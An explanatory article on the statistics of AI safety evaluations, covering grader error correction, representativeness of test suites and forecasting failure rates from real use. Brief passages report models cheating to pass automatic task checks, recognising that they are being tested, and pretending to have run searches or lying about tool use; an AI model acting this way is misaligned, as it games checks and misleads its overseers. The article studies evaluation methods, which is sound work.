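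The grader flagged 12 of the 200 responses in the invented suite, or 6%. If its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 97%, the corrected failure rate is 0.03/0.87, or 3.4%. That would mean about seven responses were true failures, and the grader caught six of them and flagged six others by mistake. If its specificity is 94% instead, the corrected rate is zero.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 100% |
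|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 97% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 99% | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 6.0% |

Specificity matters much more than sensitivity here because almost all the responses are acceptable, which gives the grader many more chances to flag one wrongly than to miss a failure. At the 3.4% estimate, an error of one percentage point in the specificity moves the corrected rate by 1.1 points, while the same error in the sensitivity moves it by 0.04 points.

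Suppose the 97% comes from 100 responses that people labelled acceptable, of which the grader wrongly flagged three. The exact 95% interval for the specificity runs from 91.5% to 99.4%. Over that range, the corrected failure rate goes from zero to 6.0%, even if the evaluator knows the flagged rate and the sensitivity perfectly. Narrowing this part of the uncertainty to one percentage point either way would take about 1,400 responses labelled acceptable, seven times as many responses as the suite produced.

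Measuring lower failure rates requires an even better grader. Anthropic's 0.47% failure rate for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai could consist entirely of false flags if the grader's specificity were 99.53%.

### Carrying the grader's uncertainty into the interval

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the Rogan-Gladen correction with an interval that allows for the limited number of reference labels. With n test responses, m₀ labelled acceptable responses and m₁ labelled failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

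[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

They count correct answers rather than failures, so their "sensitivity" is the specificity used here. They also add a few imaginary observations to each count when calculating the interval, which improves its coverage in small samples.

Suppose the grader passed 97 of 100 acceptable responses and caught 45 of 50 true failures. The 95% interval for the invented suite is then 0% to 9.2%, even if the 200 responses are independent. With the effective sample of 71, it is 0% to about 13.5%. In the independent case, uncertainty about specificity contributes slightly more than half of the variance, and uncertainty about sensitivity contributes less than 1%.

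Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with a grader that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time at all 21 true rates they tried, while the uncorrected intervals almost never contained it except at a few of those rates. They also applied the correction to data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. These corrected intervals contained the human result 95% to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven graders they examined on this data was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

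A fixed number of labels gives a more precise estimate if the evaluator divides them well between failures and acceptable responses. In the invented case, an approximation by Lee and colleagues suggests labelling about nine acceptable responses for every failure, while minimising the variance formula directly gives about 16. The ratios differ because the approximation assumes that the flagged rate is close to the true rate.

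Finding true failures to label is also difficult. With a true failure rate of 3.4%, an evaluator would have to read about 1,450 random responses to find 50. Searching only the flagged responses would be quicker, but it would find only failures the grader caught, so the measured sensitivity would be 100% however many failures the grader missed.

A Bayesian model can instead integrate out sensitivity and specificity, averaging over all plausible pairs of values and giving more weight to pairs that fit the 12 flags well. With flat priors, the same reference labels give Beta(46, 6) for sensitivity and Beta(98, 4) for specificity. With a flat prior on the true failure rate too, its 95% credible interval runs from about 0.3% to 9%, with a median near 3.6%. Unlike the formula, the model cannot give a negative rate. The interval's lower limit is above zero mainly because the flat prior gives little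 weight to very low failure rates.

### Labelling a random sample of the responses

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the flagged rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the test responses, and the evaluator subtracts the grader's average error on that sample:

estimate = flagged rate on all responses − (flagged rate in the sample − human failure rate in the sample)

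Suppose the grader also flags 6% of the responses in a much larger test, and people label 1,000 responses from that test. If the grader flagged 60 of these and people find 34 failures in the same 1,000, the grader's rate is 2.6 percentage points too high in the sample, so the estimate for the whole test is 6% − 2.6%, or 3.4%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares PPI with several alternatives and considers how many failures a flag represents on average. With the error rates above, only 52% of flagged responses and 0.4% of unflagged ones are true failures. The most precise estimate therefore counts each flag as roughly half a failure, whereas ordinary PPI counts it as a whole one. A variant called PPI++ uses the data to choose how much each flag counts. For right-or-wrong labels and large samples, PPI++ is as precise as the best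 possible estimator, and so is maximum likelihood, which estimates the failure rate and both error rates together.

The values in the table come from the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues. They assume the invented failure rate and error rates, human labels for 1,000 randomly chosen responses, and an unlimited number of graded responses.

| Method | Main assumption | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
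| Human labels only | The labelled responses are a random sample | 0.58 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | The grader's error rates are the same on labelled and test responses | 0.64 points |
| PPI | The labelled responses are a random sample | 0.56 points |
| PPI++, efficient estimator or maximum likelihood | The labelled responses are a random sample | 0.43 points |

Here the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the grader, and ordinary PPI is barely more precise than that. PPI++ is as precise as about 1,800 human labels alone would be.

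That advantage depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones, which varies with how common failures are. Arawjo finds that a grader is worth using from a ρ² of about 0.4, and that below 0.2 it adds almost nothing to the human labels. The grader in the example has a ρ² of 0.45, but this would drop to 0.20 if the true failure rate fell to 1% and the grader's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The same grader therefore becomes less useful for measuring a model as the model becomes safer.

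Arawjo warns that high agreement between the grader and people doesn't justify skipping the correction. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, and call values above 0.8 "almost perfect". In Arawjo's simulations of right-or-wrong labels, graders with a kappa of 0.81 could lead to a false finding in about 37% of comparisons between equally good systems, when the intended rate was 5%. A grader that favours one system's style can agree with people on most responses and still bias the comparison towards that system.

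Arawjo's free Python package, *evalstats*, applies a version of PPI++ to intervals and to nine common statistical tests. The user supplies human labels for a random selection of items and should tune the grader on other data, because a grader tuned on the labelled items will look more accurate than it is. The package requires at least 15 human labels, with 30 recommended, for each model or condition. It cannot yet combine the correction with repeated runs, so an evaluator could use it on only one of the four trials of each invented item.

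Thirty labels are too few when failures are rare. With the example's error rates, there is a 37% chance that the grader makes no mistakes on 30 random responses. PPI would then treat the grader as perfect and leave the 6% uncorrected. As a stopgap for such cases, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary responses to the labelled sample, one wrongly flagged and one wrongly passed. This widens the interval without changing the estimated bias.

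In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use constrained maximum likelihood to make better use of a small labelled sample. Their method limits the grader's error rates to 75% credible intervals calculated from the reference labels. For example, three wrong flags in 100 would restrict the specificity to between about 93.8% and 98.1%. The resulting estimates vary less but have some bias, because the true value may lie outside the interval.

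On data sets of toxic comments and unsafe model responses, the method lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as adding 10% more human labels would. A stratified version, which groups responses by how confident the grader is, lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels. The tested models had 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and probably failed more often than current systems do, so the gains may differ when failures are rare. Shen and colleagues also prove that, when the error rates are set to fixed values and failures are rare, most of the bias comes from using the wrong rate of false flags. The main danger for an evaluator using the method is therefore a badly chosen range for specificity.

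### When a correction makes the estimate worse

Evaluators often collect reference labels from sets with many failures, because they can learn more about the grader from such sets. PPI gives wrong answers with these labels. Suppose half of the labelled responses are true failures. The grader in the example would flag 46.5% of the labelled responses, 3.5 points too few, so PPI would add 3.5 points to the 6% and report 9.5% instead of 3.4%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 3.4%, since it uses only the grader's error rates among true failures and among other responses. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its lower precision.

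This method relies on the grader making mistakes at the same rates on the labelled responses and the new ones. The labelled failures may be unusually obvious, or the new model may write in a style that the grader misjudges more often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when an evaluator estimates the error rates on one model and reuses them for another.

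Suppose two models both have a true failure rate of 3.4%, but the grader's specificity is 97% on model A and 95% on model B, perhaps because B adds more detail to its refusals. The flagged rates are 6.0% and 7.9%. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 3.4% and 5.6%. The false gap grows from 1.9 points to 2.2 because the correction divides it by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0.87 for A. With a J of 0.3, the gap would more than triple.

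Fiedler found a much larger error in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. According to the raw labels of one grader, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points less accurate. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates increased this apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The grader's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's, so its labels contained almost no information about Gemma. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval narrowly excluded the true difference.

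Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between them, before relying on a corrected comparison. Even if the difference is small, applying the same correction to both models can mislead. On mathematics questions, the two models were nearly equal and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still made Gemma look clearly worse. An evaluator comparing a new model with its predecessor therefore needs reference labels for both.

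### A grader that flags nothing

In *Catching One in Five* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Lei studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model graded each test conversation, and people reviewed the transcripts. In one batch, the grader caught two of the nine recurring problems that people had found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, although the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. Over all the batches combined, it caught about 18% of the defects that people found.

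Most of the misses came mainly from the rest of the grading system, not the language model's judgement. The model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Its scoring form had no category for problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation, and it recorded 113 of 114 such problems under "brand voice". The final pass-or-fail check did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. An evaluator measuring sensitivity should therefore test the whole system that produces the published label, because testing the language model alone would have missed the fault.

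The Rogan-Gladen formula cannot give a useful estimate when the flagged rate is zero. Its numerator becomes Sp − 1, so the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero flagged rate cannot bound the true rate without separate human data. If those data measure sensitivity, the evaluator can calculate a bound. After no flags in 100 independent conversations, the chance of a flag is at most about 3% with 95% confidence. The true failure rate is therefore at most 3% divided by the sensitivity, which is 3.3% if the sensitivity is 90% and 15% if it is 20%. If the sensitivity could be 3% or lower, every conversation might contain a failure. In the batch with no flags, the check missed all 23 confirmed defects, so a sensitivity that low was quite possible.

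This was one company's study of its own product, with simulated customers and scenarios that favoured the kinds of defect the check was worst at finding. Human reviewers also missed defects. Two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. All the corrections above assume that human labels are correct, so if people overlook failures, the corrected rate will also be too low.

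### Grader errors and difficulty

The 3.4% estimate is also hard to reconcile with which items the grader flagged. If specificity were 97% on every response, the grader would falsely flag about five of the 160 responses to plain requests on average. The chance of it flagging none, as in the invented data, would be 0.8%. Correcting the two kinds of request separately gives a failure rate of −3.4% for the plain ones, which is impossible, and 31% for the reworded ones. The overall 3.4% is the average of these two rates, weighted by each kind's share of the suite. Replacing the negative rate with zero raises the overall rate to 6.2%, slightly above the uncorrected 6%.

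The grader probably makes fewer mistakes on plain requests, where the model just refuses, than on reworded ones, where the model may give a long and ambiguous answer. The evaluator would therefore need to know the grader's specificity on reworded requests. If it is 85%, the estimated overall failure rate falls to 4%, and if it is 70%, the estimate falls to zero. Reference labels from plain requests would not help the evaluator determine which specificity is correct.

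Item difficulty also affects how the evaluator should interpret a single flag. When the grader flags one of four responses to a request, the model may have failed or the grader may have made an error. With the distribution of difficulty fitted to the reworded requests and a random false flag rate of 3%, such a flag marks a true failure nearly 75% of the time. On a plain request with a failure probability of one in 1,000, it would mark a true failure about 3% of the time.

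Grading a response again can expose a random error. If the grader wrongly flags 3% of acceptable responses at random, a second run will usually pass a response that the first run flagged by mistake. Taking the majority of three runs would cut the false flag rate to about 0.3%. But a grader that mistakes any mention of a dose for harmful advice will flag an acceptable response that mentions one every time, so repeated grading will make the wrong label look reliable.

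Running an item more often doesn't separate the model's failures from the grader's errors. Suppose the grader flags 25% of a million responses to one item as failures. The grader may be perfect and the model may fail 25% of the time, or the model may never fail and the grader may wrongly flag a quarter of its responses. The model may also fail 5% of the time, with the grader catching every failure and wrongly flagging 21% of the other responses. The evaluator observes one flagged rate per item, but that rate depends on three unknowns: the item's failure probability and the grader's sensitivity and specificity on that item.

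Using several graders provides more information. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that estimates each rater's error rates without reference labels by summing over the possible true labels. It assumes that raters make mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. Two graders can produce four combinations of labels, whose frequencies provide three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns, which are the failure rate, two sensitivities and two specificities. With three graders, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, so a solution becomes possible.

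Even then, the model would fit the data equally well if "failure" and "acceptable" swapped meanings and every grader were usually wrong instead of usually right. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) rules this out by requiring each grader's J to be above zero.

They also drop the assumption that all items are equally easy to label. Their model includes each rater's sensitivity and specificity, the difficulty and discrimination parameters of item response theory, and a chance of guessing correctly. They tested it on about 4,000 dental X-rays, each rated by five dentists, and on about 3,000 pairs of sentences rated by nearly 200 online workers. The Dawid-Skene model predicted that raters would split on more items than they did. A version of their model with difficulty and discrimination but no guessing predicted left-out ratings best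 on both data sets.

Shared difficulty matters for safety grading because it leads graders to make the same mistakes. Under Dawid and Skene's assumption, two graders with 97% specificity would both flag an acceptable response only 0.09% of the time, so agreement between them would be strong evidence of a failure. If the same responses confuse both graders, they will agree on a wrong label much more often. The model of Han and colleagues allows for this to some extent, but it cannot detect an error that all the graders share. Its "difficulty" also describes how hard an item is to label, not how likely a request is to make a model fail. A safety evaluation would need both quantities, and flags alone cannot fully separate them.

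There is some evidence that language models' grading errors are concentrated on particular responses. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open models grade students' answers to science questions. Gemma 3 12B, the most robust of the models they compared in detail, correctly graded only 16.6% of the hardest fifth of responses in one data set. As difficulty rose, the graders increasingly labelled answers of every other kind "partially correct", and they often marked difficult answers that were partially correct as fully correct. Cong and colleagues estimated difficulty from the same grading errors, so some decline in accuracy with difficulty was inevitable. However, they separately measured how much each answer differed in meaning from the reference answer, and the difficult answers tended to differ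 more.

For a small suite, a simpler remedy is to have people read the responses. Suppose they check all 12 flagged responses in the invented suite and confirm ten as failures, then check a random 100 of the other 188 and find none. With 95% confidence, the grader missed at most three failures, so between 5% and 6.5% of the 200 responses were failures. This takes 112 human labels and requires no estimate of sensitivity or specificity. The range applies only to these 200 responses and doesn't account for the uncertainty from having just 50 items.

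### When the scoring rule decides the result

People who read the responses still need a rule for what counts as a failure. In June 2026, METR estimated a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated by passing the automatic check without doing the task as intended. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

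When a model appears to succeed on most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve reaches 50% at a task length beyond those tested, and relabelling a few runs can move that point a long way. More reference labels would not have settled which figure to use, because two people could agree that the model had cheated on a run and still disagree about whether to count it as a success.

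## Whether a curated test suite can stand for a wider population

Even with perfect grading, an evaluator would learn only how often the model failed the requests in the suite. To estimate how often it fails on other requests, evaluators usually assume that the items are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Common ways of building a test suite violate this assumption.

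### What exchangeability allows

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem about sequences that could continue forever and stay exchangeable. The results of such a sequence behave like independent draws from a single unknown distribution. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, apply the theorem to AI benchmarks. If each item runs once and either fails or doesn't, the unknown distribution comes down to one number, the population failure rate θ. The probability of any particular sequence with k failures in n items is then

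∫ θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k) × π(θ) dθ

where π(θ) is the prior on θ. An evaluator who judges the items exchangeable in this sense can analyse them as independent draws with one unknown failure rate, even if nobody drew them at random.

Lin and colleagues point out that the condition that the sequence could continue forever rules out negative covariance between items, because a failure on one item raises the estimate of θ and so the expected chance of failure on the next. A quota can make the covariance negative. Suppose someone reads the invented items in random order and knows that exactly ten are reworded. Every reworded item they find leaves fewer to come, so a failure now makes later failures slightly less likely. The 50 shuffled items are exchangeable, but they cannot be the start of an endless exchangeable sequence. Treating them as independent draws overstates the uncertainty, which is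 why fixing the mix lowered the standard error from 2.8 to 2.3 points.

Analysts judge exchangeability from what they know, so two people can reasonably disagree about the same items. An outsider who receives the 50 results without labels may treat the items as exchangeable, but the evaluator who knows which ten are reworded cannot. The concentration of failures in the reworded items is evidence against exchangeability, but no data can prove that items are exchangeable. Lin and colleagues likewise describe non-negative covariance as necessary but not sufficient for infinite exchangeability.

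Even exchangeable items represent only the process that produced them. If one contractor writes 50 jailbreaks, the results may predict how often the model would fail on that contractor's next 50, but not how often it would fail on someone else's. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, note that a benchmark's curator implicitly constructs the population of questions by choosing what to include.

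Jo and Wilson also separate choosing a question from choosing its wording. A curator might choose questions independently but phrase them all in a similar style. With one wording per question, nobody can tell whether the model struggles with the question or the phrasing. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, using many rewordings of each question. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the average over the rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. They therefore recommend testing several rewordings of each question, which gives a better estimate for the kinds of rewording tested. However, rewordings generated by software may also share a style.

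### Quotas that differ from use

Evaluators usually decide how many items of each kind to include, so the mix reflects their plans and not what users send. The remedy is to estimate a failure rate for each kind of item, or *stratum*, and weight it by that stratum's share of the population:

population failure rate = Σ (share of stratum × failure rate in stratum)

For the invented suite, this gives the rates calculated earlier: 0.3% if 1% of use is adversarial and 15% if half is. The overall standard error also changes, because the 11.7-point standard error for reworded requests is weighted by the same share of use. If half of use is adversarial, the overall standard error is 5.8 points, since half of the estimate then depends on ten items. With 25 reworded items of the same kind, it would be about 3.7 points.

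Reweighting can also change which of two models looks safer. Suppose a second model fails 2% of plain requests and 10% of reworded ones.

| Share of reworded requests | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 20%, as in the suite | 6% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 15% | 6% |

The first model is safer if fewer than about 9% of requests are reworded, and the second is safer otherwise. Rankings are not always this sensitive. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the results of 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU in three ways: equally by subject, in proportion to the number of questions, and with double weight on 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The models ranked in the same order each time, although their scores changed.

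If 1% of use is adversarial, plain requests are the main source of uncertainty. A 1% failure rate on them would add about one percentage point to the total, over three times as much as the reworded requests contribute. The suite cannot rule this out, because the upper bound on the plain failure rate is between 1.9% and 7.2%. An evaluator who expects mostly ordinary use should therefore add plain items, even though they seem uninteresting because none failed in the suite.

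The weights have to come from evidence about use, like the operational profile that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues require. Suppose the evaluator reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds ten reworded requests. The 95% Wilson interval for their share is 0.5% to 1.8%. If the failure rate is 30% on reworded requests and 0% on the rest, the population failure rate would be between 0.16% and 0.55%. This range ignores uncertainty in the two failure rates and assumes that users' reworded requests are about as hard as the evaluator's.

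Reweighting does not help if some items don't belong in their stratum. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, cites a set of supposedly harmful prompts that included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from its predecessor's 0.943. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations.

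### Items kept because earlier models failed them

Test authors often drop items that current models pass, because those items no longer show progress. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that it would replace an older set of disallowed requests, on which recent models scored almost perfectly, with a harder one. It called the harder set representative of production data. The GPT-5.5 system card describes the set more precisely as representative of *challenging* examples, built around cases where existing models did not yet respond ideally. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

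An invented example shows how this kind of selection distorts a failure rate. An evaluator has 1,000 candidate requests. An earlier model fails 100 of them half the time and the other 900 only 2% of the time, so its overall failure rate is 6.8%. The evaluator runs the earlier model once on each request and keeps the requests it fails. On average, these will be 50 hard requests and 18 easy ones that the model failed by chance. The table shows the failure rates of the earlier model and of three possible new models, all of which also have a 6.8% failure rate over the full 1,000 requests.

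| Model | All 1,000 requests | The 68 kept requests |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, run used for selection | 6.8% | 100% |
| Earlier model, run again | 6.8% | 37% |
| New model with the same hard requests | 6.8% | 37% |
| New model sharing half of the hard requests | 6.8% | 20% |
| New model with unrelated hard requests | 6.8% | 6.8% |

If the evaluator compares the three new models with the earlier model's selection run, all three seem to be large improvements. Rerunning the earlier model removes the effect of luck, but the comparison is still unfair because the evaluator chose the items for that model's weaknesses. A new model with different weaknesses would look more than five times safer.

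The way items are selected can change a test suite's results. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) studied ImageNet-v2, a set of images meant to match an older set in how easily people recognised the labelled object. Its creators selected images using noisy measurements of recognisability, so the chosen images were probably harder to recognise than the measurements suggested. New measurements reduced the accuracy gap between the two sets to 5.7 points, though some of the same bias remained. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered language tests by removing examples that were easy for a chosen model. Using a stronger model as the filter lowered every tested model's score, and the models' ranking depended on the filter model.

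Selecting hard items is still useful. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) defends filtering as a way to remove examples that models can solve through accidental patterns. After filtering, the best scores fell by 30 points on one language test and 20 points on ImageNet, which suggests that the original scores had exaggerated the models' abilities. In safety work, a set of known weaknesses is a good way to check whether a developer has fixed them, but the failure rate on that set does not estimate the failure rate in a wider population.

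An evaluator who saved the rejected requests can correct for the selection. In the example, the earlier model fails 37.3% of the 68 kept requests on a new run and about 4.6% of the 932 rejected ones. Weighting the two rates by their shares of the pool gives 6.8% again. A random sample of the rejected requests is enough to estimate their failure rate. If the evaluator discarded the rejected requests, reweighting the remaining 68 cannot recover the population failure rate.

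Runs used to choose the test items should not count towards the result. Likewise, runs used to pick the best of several models should not count towards that model's score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, ranking models on one half and checking the winner on the other. The winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average. A statistical adjustment reduced this error to 0.73 points, while the second half gave an unbiased estimate because it was not used in the ranking.

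### Near-copies with no recorded source

Clustered standard errors can account for items that share a template, but only if the evaluator knows which items do. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), accepted for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a way to infer the groups from the text. A small language model turns each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and prompts with similar embeddings go into the same cluster.

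The statistical model treats the number of clusters as unknown and averages over plausible values, giving more weight to groupings that fit the test results well. All prompts in a cluster share one success probability, which has a flat prior. The overall rate is the average of the cluster rates, with each cluster counting equally.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of attack prompts and two 2.8-billion-parameter language models, running every prompt 25 times. The method's error in predicting results on held-out prompts was 4% to 73% lower than that of statistical models that ignored the clusters. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

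The 4% to 73% reduction in error applies to predictions for individual prompts. It doesn't show that estimates of the overall failure rate improved by the same amount, because nobody knew the true rate for a wider population. The sets were also small, with 36 to 64 prompts each.

Giving each cluster equal weight changes the population that the estimate describes. Suppose the three reworded requests that failed 4, 3 and 2 times in the invented suite are near-copies of one template, and the other seven are unrelated. The three form a cluster with a failure rate of 75%, and averaging that cluster with the other seven requests gives 19%, compared with 30% when every request counts equally. The lower figure is right if one in eight reworded requests in real use follows that template, and the higher one if three in ten do, but an evaluator cannot tell from the text of the prompts which share is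 closer.

For one model and one type of attack, the ordinary interval was 22% to 40%, while the clustered method gave 24% to 28%. Allowing for fewer independent samples would normally widen the interval. The clustered interval is narrower because it covers uncertainty about the success rates of the clusters in the test, but not about which other clusters the test might have included, so it is too narrow for a wider population of attacks.

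Embeddings may also group items by the wrong feature. For example, they may group requests by subject when the requests that fail together are on different subjects but use the same role-play trick. An evaluator can check the inferred groups by testing whether items in the same group fail together more often than items in different groups, although this needs more failures than the invented suite has.

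### Suites that models have seen or can recognise

All the remedies so far assume that a model behaves the same way on a test item as it would in use. This may be false if the developer trained the model on the test items or if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model fails 30% of adversarially reworded requests in real use, but 10% when it recognises a test. If these requests make up half of real use and the model never fails on the rest, reweighting the test results gives a failure rate of 5%, while the true rate is 15%. Reweighting can't recover the missing failures because they never occurred in the test.

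Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes generalising to more items of the same kind from generalising to the property the test is meant to measure. More items and narrower intervals help only with the first. In the chapter's example, a coding benchmark gives stable scores, but the best models do well because they have memorised solutions from a tutorial website. The chapter also warns that if regulators rely on a public safety benchmark, developers may learn to do well on its items without fixing the underlying risks.

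In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from six groups of ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. This shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise tests when asked, not that it does so during a test or behaves differently as a result. But the model explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of its reasoning records from two groups of alignment evaluations, compared with 0.018% in real use.

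Keeping test items secret helps prevent developers from training models on them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot access. An evaluator with a public suite can also write a matching private set and compare the failure rates. A much lower rate on the public items would suggest that the model was trained on them. Neither approach prevents a model from recognising a secret test by its style, so the items must also look like real use.

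### Strata with no items

Reweighting relies on *partial exchangeability*, where items are exchangeable with others in their own stratum but not with items in other strata. The 40 plain requests can stand for other plain requests, and the ten reworded ones for other reworded requests. Lin and colleagues analyse MMLU similarly, using a hierarchical model that gives each subject its own accuracy.

Narrower strata make the assumption more believable but leave fewer items in each. Anthropic's test of harmful requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. A suite of 50 items would leave at least 62 of them empty.

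Suppose 5% of real requests include an image, and the suite contains none. If the model fails 6% of text-only requests, its overall failure rate could be from 5.7% to 10.7%. Adding more text-only items would not narrow this range.

A hierarchical model can estimate the failure rate in the missing stratum, but only by assuming that it resembles the tested ones. The invented suite has just two strata, with failure rates of 0% and 30%, so it provides almost no information about a third. Even if a suite has many strata, the reason others are missing may also affect their failure rates. For example, a team might skip a language because nobody on the team speaks it, and the same team is unlikely to have trained the model well in that language.

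Testing a few items from a category is much better than testing none. If the evaluator tests ten independent requests with images and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for such requests is 26%. The most they could add to the overall failure rate then falls from five percentage points to 1.3. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends setting a minimum number of items for each category before writing the test, though this only works for categories that somebody has thought of.

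### Whether to report a population rate at all

Given these difficulties, an evaluator could report only the suite failure rate. This requires no guess about what users do, and it allows fair comparisons between successive models as long as the items stay the same and nobody has trained on them. Lin and colleagues also show that a random subset of the items can estimate the full suite's score without any model of how the items are related. For a random 1,000 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, a bound that needs no such model puts the subset's score within about four points of the full score, with 95% confidence.

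A population failure rate also gives the evaluator more freedom to choose a flattering number. A developer who assumes that 1% of use is adversarial can lower the reported failure rate from 6% to 0.3% without running another test. Outsiders who cannot see the developer's usage data cannot check that assumption.

The main argument on the other side is that release decisions concern real use, not just the 50 prompts in the suite. Stanford AIMS Lab observes that people report benchmark scores because they expect them to generalise. If a report gives only the suite failure rate, readers will probably apply it to real use, and so assume without noticing that one real request in five is reworded. Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft guidance cite a growing number of reports that AI agents perform differently in deployment than on benchmarks. NIST lets evaluators choose which rate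 to estimate but wants them to say which one a result describes.

The case for reporting a population rate with its assumptions stated is stronger, because readers can challenge a stated 1% share of reworded requests but may never notice an implied 20% share. The report should also give the failure rate for each stratum, so that readers can apply their own weights. When people disagree about the weights, the evaluator can calculate the weights at which the decision would change. If a developer requires a failure rate below 1%, the invented model meets the requirement when fewer than 3.3% of requests are reworded, taking the observed rates as exact, so people who disagree about whether the share is 0.5% or 2% would still agree about the decision.

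### Sampling from real use

A developer with an existing product can take most of its test items from real conversations instead of writing them. Williams and colleagues took random conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. A language model then graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The mix of requests comes from actual users and includes kinds that an evaluator would not have thought of.

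The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared their forecasts with the rates later measured in real use. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where the method could be compared with OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, it was right 92% of the time and the prompts were right 54% of the time.

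Predicting the size of a failure rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's, though they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

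These comparisons use the same grader before and after release. If the grader misses half of all failures both times, the forecast can match the later measurement exactly even though both are half the true rate.

OpenAI reported one such estimate for GPT-5.5. It expected about 0.056% of all conversation turns to violate its harassment policy, before other safeguards were applied. The same model failed on 17.8% of the challenging prompts for harassment. The second rate is more than 300 times the first, partly because OpenAI chose the challenging prompts for their difficulty and partly because few ordinary conversations involve harassment.

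Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. For five OpenAI models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in real use. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. WildChat contains few conversations of that kind, and about two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages.

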